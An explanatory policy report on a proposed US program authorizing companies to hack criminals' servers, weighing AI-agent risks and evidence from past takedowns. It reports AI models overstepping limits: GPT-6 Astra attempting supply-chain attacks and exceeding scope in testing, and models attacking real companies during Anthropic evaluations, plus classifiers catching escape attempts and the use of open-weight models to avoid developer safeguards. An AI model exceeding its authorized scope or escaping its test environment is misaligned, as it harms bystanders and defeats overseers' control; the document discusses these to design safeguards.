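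Newer models may be better at keeping to their instructions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. But independent tests found violations of scope and gaps in monitoring, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article published by the security vendor Socket. Both accounts can be right, because a model can improve a great deal and still sometimes break its limits. The directors would need to know how often it does so in operations like the one they are reviewing. They could require a company to measure this on a copy of the target's likely setup before they approve the real attack.

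The memorandum's stop rule applies once a company "discovers" that it has exceeded the approved limits. If an AI agent acts every ten seconds and its supervisor reads the log once an hour, the agent could take 360 steps before the company discovers the breach.

### Who answers for an agent's choices?

Cooper and Chertoff argue that an AI agent that bypasses its operational limits or human oversight is "by definition" outside government supervision, so its conduct could create significant liability. They advise companies that use agents to examine what immunity or other protection they would have. Crowell & Moring adds that agents make an operation more likely to exceed its approval, and the company could then lose its bond or face lawsuits "at machine speed."

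The argument holds when an agent attacks a server the directors did not approve, because the company could lose most of its legal protection. Criminal charges would still be unlikely if the company had taken reasonable care. A negligence suit is the greater danger, since the server's owner could ask why the company had let the agent run unsupervised overnight.

The outcome is less clear when an agent stays on the approved server but chooses a method nobody foresaw. A broad approval might cover the method, but an injured bystander could argue that the company's software, rather than the government, made the harmful choice. A narrow approval gives the company a better defense as long as the agent complies, but is easier for the agent to exceed. A company would therefore want the approval to mention the agent, describe what it may decide for itself, and list the actions that need a person's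 consent.

### Would AI developers allow it?

A participating company that wanted to use another company's AI model would also need the developer's permission. No major developer is known to have announced whether its usage policy allows operations under the program. Unlike an ordinary security test, the work would involve breaking into a computer without the owner's consent, so it would closely resemble the conduct that developers try to prevent.

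OpenAI's safeguards show how this could become a practical problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to get disallowed cyber help from the models, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also sets stricter limits on accounts it considers high risk. If a contractor used an ordinary account, the model could refuse to continue halfway through an operation. The contractor could show OpenAI its federal approval and ask for an exception, but OpenAI would then learn about the covert operation and might not want to be associated with it.

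AISI got its results with these safeguards turned off. A participating company could match that performance only if OpenAI gave it similar access or it found another equally capable model.

A company could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, to keep the operation's details from the developer. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on AISI's cyber evaluations. By mid-2026 they matched the best closed models from four months earlier, at a fraction of the cost, according to The Decoder. AISI cautioned against using this to predict whether they would also match the large gains that closed models had made in the spring. An older or weaker model might still be good enough to hack a poorly protected scam server.

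### Criminals have agents too

Criminals are already using the same technology. In September, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the record rate at which software makers were fixing flaws. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining agent software originally written for security testing with cheap open models, or with closed models they accessed through illegal resellers.

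The NCSC says these tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of them, Artex, which was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. But the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), likewise predicts that AI will increase the speed and scale of attacks without fundamentally changing attackers' goals.

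Some profit-driven groups are using AI for more than help with individual scripts. The security vendor ReversingLabs cites research by Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence team, on a group Talos calls UAT-10147. A Talos researcher described the group as moving toward "semiautonomous offensive orchestration," in which AI agents handle much of an intrusion. Talos has also called AI a "true force multiplier" for capable attackers.

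Supporters of the program could reasonably argue that the government needs AI agents to keep up with criminals. Refusals by the major developers may hinder a law-abiding contractor more than a gang that buys its access from an illegal reseller. A gang with agents could also set up new servers while the directors are still considering an attack on the old ones.

The NCSC says criminals' AI agents are noisy and easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier. An agent that tried every possible way into a server could ruin a surveillance operation, which is supposed to stay hidden. Noise matters less when the goal is to take a server offline, but an agent's mistakes do the most damage in those operations. AISI's test did not show whether agents can avoid detection, because nobody was watching the network.

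### The case that agents are easier to control

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some security experts think companies can largely keep AI agents in check with established security controls and policy choices.

A company can confine an AI agent more tightly than it can confine a person. It can route all the agent's traffic through a gateway that connects only to the approved addresses, end its access when the approval expires, and record every command. A human operator also leaves logs, but can use another computer, remember a password or leave an embarrassing detail out of the report. If the NCC received an agent's log directly, it would depend much less on companies to admit their own mistakes.

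Software can also stop an agent before it acts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that looks for signs that a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A participating company could build something similar to catch attempts to reach a server the approval doesn't cover, and it could check each action more quickly than a supervisor could check a human operator's every keystroke.

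These controls work only if they are configured correctly. The models that attacked real companies during Anthropic's evaluations were able to do so because somebody had misconfigured the test environment. A later search found more misconfigurations in Anthropic's own testing setup, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. A gateway also controls which addresses an agent can reach but has little effect on what it does there. If a gang and a clinic share a server, the agent can wipe the clinic's records without leaving the approved address.

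For this reason, a person should have to approve destructive steps separately. An agent could break in, copy the gang's files, list everything else on the server, and then wait. An operator would check the list for other customers before allowing the agent to delete anything. This check would take perhaps an hour per operation. At $200 an hour, it would cost more than the median GPT-6.2 Astra run but far less than a lawsuit. The memorandum would allow the directors to require the check whenever they approve an operation that involves an agent.

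## Do such operations reduce cybercrime?

The program has no published results, so the best evidence of what it could achieve comes from earlier operations against cybercriminals. Most of those operations interrupted a criminal service for a few hours to several months. Few are known to have reduced total cybercrime for longer than that.

| Operation | Who acted, and on what authority | When the target came back |
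|---|---|---|
| Trickbot, October 2020 | Microsoft, under a US civil court order; Cyber Command, under military authority | It never fully stopped |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Police in eight countries, under their national laws | November 2021 |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | The FBI, under US warrants, with European police | December 2023 |
| LockBit, February 2024 | Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and other police forces, under their national laws | Within a week, but weakened |
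| Lumma Stealer, May 2025 | The Justice Department, under a criminal warrant; Microsoft, under a civil court order | Near its old level by July 2025 |
| Operation Endgame, May 2025 | European and North American police, under their national laws | One target, DanaBot, returned in November 2025 |
| IPIDEA, January 2026 | Google, with a US court's approval | Nearly half strength within hours |

### Malware networks that returned

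Trickbot was a botnet that gave other criminals, including ransomware gangs, a way into infected computers. Microsoft got a court order against Trickbot's servers, and Cyber Command sent the infected machines false settings that cut them off from their operators. Microsoft reported that it and its partners had disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94 percent, a result Steptoe misattributes to Cyber Command. The operators had set up 59 of the 128 after the action began, and Trickbot went on infecting computers for more than a year.

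The police operation against Emotet, a similar botnet, had a longer-lasting effect. Officers took control of its servers and redirected infected computers to police machines. In April 2021 they used this connection to remove the malware. Emotet stayed inactive for almost ten months, probably in part because its operators had lost their infected computers as well as their servers. The operators then used Trickbot to rebuild it.

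The FBI did something similar to Qakbot. It first used informants to infiltrate the group, according to DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, and later redirected traffic from about 700,000 infected computers to its own servers, which it used to uninstall the malware. It also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency but announced no arrests. Emails carrying a new version of Qakbot appeared less than four months later. In 2025 US prosecutors alleged that after the operation the group's leader found other ways into companies' networks and continued to take part in ransomware attacks. Counting only Qakbot infections would therefore overstate what the operation achieved.

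Operation Endgame targeted several malware families at once, on the theory that many ransomware gangs depend on the same few suppliers. In May 2025 police took down about 300 servers and 650 domains and obtained 20 arrest warrants. The malware families included Trickbot and Qakbot, which governments had already disrupted once.

Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency tracing to investigators, argues in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) that attacking suppliers that cybercriminals share raises costs across the criminal economy. It concedes that these operations have not drastically reduced the number of ransomware attacks.

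### LockBit's damaged reputation

LockBit's affiliates, the criminals who used its ransomware, gave the gang a share of each ransom. In February 2024 the NCA and its partners infiltrated LockBit's systems, seized servers and took over the website where the gang published stolen data. They used the site to publish information about LockBit. The gang was back online a week later.

Yet LockBit did not fully recover. The NCA said in May 2024 that the gang's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 percent and that its active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. The agency was judging its own work after only three months, and affiliates who left could have joined another gang. But Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) also does not list LockBit among the leading groups in the ransomware cases the company handled in the third quarter of 2026.

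Through the operation, police also found that LockBit had kept data that victims had paid to have deleted, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). A company that knows this has less reason to pay any gang for a promise of deletion. A surveillance operation could therefore do lasting good if the government published the findings, even if the gang replaced its servers the next day.

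Publication can itself harm victims. A recent leak of another gang's chat logs identified several victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret. Coveware also expects that, as payments for stolen data fall, some gangs will respond by returning to simpler attacks that disrupt victims' operations, which could be worse for a hospital than a data leak.

### Displacement from one network to another

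IPIDEA sold access to millions of hijacked phones and home devices, which criminals used to disguise the source of their internet traffic. In January 2026, Google took the operators to court and shut down their online storefront, according to its post *Here's how we disrupted a massive, malicious proxy network* (2026). Google also protected users' devices with Play Protect, Android's built-in security software. Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reported that the action cut the number of available devices by millions.

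The telecommunications company Lumen found that the IPIDEA network recovered to nearly half strength within hours and later grew larger than before, reaching about 10 million internet addresses, according to CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow*.

Google (2026) offered an explanation in July, when it acted with the FBI against NetNut, another such network. It said that operators who lose their own devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it. Google may therefore have permanently removed many devices from IPIDEA without cutting off IPIDEA's customers. In that case, a bank that criminals attack through these networks would notice little difference.

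The NetNut takedown shows how a sharp drop in one proxy network can obscure displacement to others. Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* reports that the number of NetNut addresses visible each hour fell by 99.9 percent in about 60 hours. But just over half of the addresses seen in the previous 30 days appeared on other proxy networks within two weeks. Layer3 warns that this share can overstate or understate displacement because home internet addresses are constantly reassigned. Some overlap also existed before the takedown. IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown* reports that 46 percent of home addresses used as proxies belong to several providers' pools.

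Google concluded that it would have to target several connected providers to have a lasting effect. This is a reasonable argument for a larger program, since many companies could act at once. But they would have to confine themselves mostly to the operators' foreign servers, because about a quarter of the hijacked addresses that Lumen sees are in the United States, where a company in the program must stop if it strays onto somebody's device.

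### The best-measured case

DDoS-for-hire services, also called booters, flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working, for as little as a few dollars a month. Researchers can count these attacks automatically, so they know far more about the effects of takedowns on booters than on most other kinds of cybercrime.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines two waves of domain seizures by the FBI and its British and Dutch partners against booters, services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. In December 2022 the police seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of the services then operating. They seized another 13 domains in May 2023. Some of the researchers had helped the police by monitoring and ranking the booters.

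The team compared attack numbers from four sources with the numbers expected from earlier trends and seasonal patterns. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, but for about six weeks at most. The second had no clear effect. Twenty-five of the 48 services from the first wave came back, typically within a day, and so did every service from the second.

The returning websites had lost 80 to 90 percent of their visitors, yet the number of attacks recovered. Customers had probably gone to new booters or found other methods. The two largest services that survived both waves accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters themselves reported. A company in the program that had to show results could truthfully report ruining a criminal's website, even if victims were no safer.

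Six weeks may overstate the takedown's effect. The first wave came just before Christmas, and two of the four sources had also recorded a significant fall around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

The researchers did find some signs of longer-term change. Twenty-three services never returned, some operators said the business had become too risky, and forum users no longer seemed to believe booters were legal. But the police had also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and made several arrests. The researchers could not separate the effects of these measures from those of the seizures.

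Advertising has sometimes worked better than force. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google ads warning people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and stopped the growth of attacks on British targets for six months, while attacks elsewhere continued to rise. The effect ended soon after the campaign. Arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, according to Professional Security's account of earlier research at Cambridge. Many booter customers are teenagers who don't realize they are breaking the law, so a warning may deter them, but it would do little to deter a ransomware gang.

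### Are ransomware gangs earning less?

Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, 8 percent less than in 2024, although gangs claimed 50 percent more victims. It estimated that 28 percent of victims paid, a record low.

The decline in ransomware payments may not be real. Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million, then raised it to $892 million as it identified more payments, The Record reported. The company thinks the 2025 total might eventually reach $900 million, which would turn the 8 percent fall into a rise of almost 1 percent, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. TRM Labs, a competitor, found that payments held steady at around $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

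The evidence is better that payments have fallen since 2023, when they reached $1.1 billion. Payments that US financial institutions reported to the Treasury Department also fell in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). A dip in 2022 ended within a year, as ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* shows, but this one has lasted longer. In the third quarter of 2026, nearly 80 percent of Coveware's cases still ended without a payment.

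Ransomware can do just as much harm when ransom payments fall, because a company that refuses to pay may still have to close its factories. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did an estimated $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total ransoms that Chainalysis traced that year. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reports that ransomware activity has since reached new highs.

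### Why it is hard to know what caused a fall

Police disrupted LockBit in February 2024. In March the operators of BlackCat, another leading gang, disappeared after a $22 million ransom payment, and an affiliate accused them of stealing its share. Companies were also improving their backups, and regulators were scrutinizing breaches more closely. Any of these could have reduced ransom payments that year, so the effect of the LockBit operation is hard to isolate.

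Name changes make it harder still to follow a group over time. Some analysts count as many as 85 active extortion groups, and no group accounted for more than 6 percent of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026. This could mean that police have destroyed the trust that held large gangs together, or that the same people now work under more names. Investigators can sometimes tell which by tracing how a group launders its money, but a victim who reports an attack usually knows only the name on the ransom note.

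The number of victims is uncertain too. Gangs sometimes repost old victims or claim another gang's, which inflates the counts from their websites, and many real victims say nothing. Thomson Reuters cites academic research suggesting that 85 percent of fraud victims never report the crime. A survey by the security company Proofpoint found that 54 percent of extorted organizations worldwide pay, nearly twice Chainalysis's figure, probably because the two companies counted different groups of victims.

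A larger gap for the program is that nearly all of this evidence concerns malware, ransomware and booters, while fraud accounts for most of the losses Americans report. Scams that rely on persuasion may recover from the loss of a server even faster than botnets do, because scammers can put up a new fake website and keep talking to the same victims by phone.

### What would hacking by companies add?

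Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit already disrupts criminal infrastructure through civil lawsuits. Google announced a disruption unit in August 2025 and said it was looking for "legal and ethical" options.

In the Lumma case, the court directed domain registries, data centers and hosting companies with a presence in the United States to shut down domains or transfer them to Microsoft. Google acted against NetNut partly through platforms it controls. It disabled the Google accounts that the operators used to send commands to infected devices, and Play Protect warned users about apps containing NetNut's code and disabled those apps. Google also shared technical information with the police and other companies.

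These methods are relatively safe because the people who carry them out control the systems involved or can answer to the court. But the methods don't work on a server at a foreign hosting company that ignores US court orders. They can also be slow. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus estimate that the Lumma order took four or five days, including two after Microsoft filed its case, while some hacking groups replace their domains in less than a day.

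A participating company could break into a gang's foreign server. It might copy the keys that unlock victims' files, learn the names of affiliates or find the password to a cryptocurrency wallet. Police have already used this kind of access against Emotet, Qakbot and LockBit. The program would add more people to do this work, perhaps against gangs too small to interest the FBI.

Companies may also notice opportunities that the government would miss. In 2025 a criminal downloaded a free trial of a product from the security company Huntress, which allowed the company's analysts to study the criminal's methods. Under the program, a company in that position could propose to follow the criminal back to other systems.

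An opportunity might pass before the operation is approved. A court order against a domain may take four days, but a hacking proposal that needs a legal review and two signatures could easily take longer. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology said at its August webinar that he wanted more operations but did not want a company to ruin a case just as the Justice Department was about to bring an indictment. He did not see how the program could achieve both aims.

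Unlike court orders, hacking can also give a company a reason to keep software flaws secret. A company that breaks in through an unknown flaw may want to use it again, and everyone else who runs the software is exposed while the flaw stays secret. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus expect large technology companies to oppose such work because they don't want anyone exploiting flaws in their products.

More hacking that only wiped servers would probably disrupt gangs for no longer than domain seizures do, because gangs can replace both. Better precedents are the Emotet operation, which cleaned victims' computers, and the LockBit operation, which made criminals distrust the service they worked with. Taking a gang's money might also have a more lasting effect, which is one reason to test it first.

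### A pilot against scammers' wallets

CSIS recommends starting with a limited pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus give a more detailed plan for testing the bounties they propose for access to targets. They want the National Security Agency and the Justice Department, including the FBI, to run pilots with low-risk targets. Both pilots would be public and unclassified so that companies and investors know what the government wants.

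Officials may not care much about low-risk targets. Government participants at the Dartmouth roundtable that informed the proposal doubted that such targets would justify the staff needed to supervise companies. Industry participants were more enthusiastic.

Seizing scammers' cryptocurrency wallets would be a good test of such operations, because cryptocurrency transactions usually leave a public record and the amount seized can be measured in dollars. A scammer can open another wallet in minutes, but has to defraud more people to refill it. The first few seizures could look more successful than later ones, because scammers would learn to move their money sooner or store their passwords on paper. Hacking is unnecessary for wallets that the government can seize with a warrant.

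The pilot would need a comparison group to show whether it reduced crime. Suppose officials identified 60 similar scam networks, chose 30 at random for operations in the first six months and left the others to ordinary law enforcement. If the number of reported victims fell only for the first 30, the operations would be the most likely reason. Officials would also have to track the total for all 60, because scammers might move from a disrupted network to an untouched one. A small pilot could not attack all 60 at once, so some networks' victims would go without this help even if there were no comparison group.

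The memorandum does not specify how to measure the program's effect on crime, and the metrics that CSIS proposes concern its governance. These four would cover the main benefits and costs:

| Measure | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of disruption | Days until the group regains half its former activity, under any name | A name change can hide the group's return |
| Money recovered | Money returned to victims, compared with the cost of the operations | Police might have recovered some of it without a company's help |
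| Victims per month | Victims of the same type of crime, across all groups | Most fraud victims never report |
| Errors | Wrong targets, harm to bystanders and interference with other agencies' work | Companies may miss or conceal their mistakes |

Counting victims is the most important of these, and the hardest. If a network defrauds 100 people a month and 85 percent of them don't report it, officials will see about 15 reports. That number could easily change by four in either direction by chance, so a fall to 11 would prove little. Across 30 such networks, officials would expect about 450 reports a month, and a fall to 330 would be much too large to explain by chance. The pilot therefore has to cover a fair number of networks, and officials should not judge it by its most dramatic operation.

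Someone outside the company should check for errors, for example by examining the full logs of a random sample of operations, including those the company considered successful. For wallets, the reviewers would need to determine whether the money belonged to the scammer, a victim or an unrelated person whose account the scammer had hijacked. They should also record near misses, such as an operator noticing a clinic's files just before wiping a server, because serious accidents may be too rare to show up in a small pilot.

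The pilot should run for at least a year after the first operations. Attacks were still well down a month after the first booter seizures, but that drop had disappeared two weeks later. Emotet was still offline six months after its takedown, but it later returned. The program's first status report, due in February 2027, will come too early to show whether any operation that companies begin this winter has reduced cybercrime.
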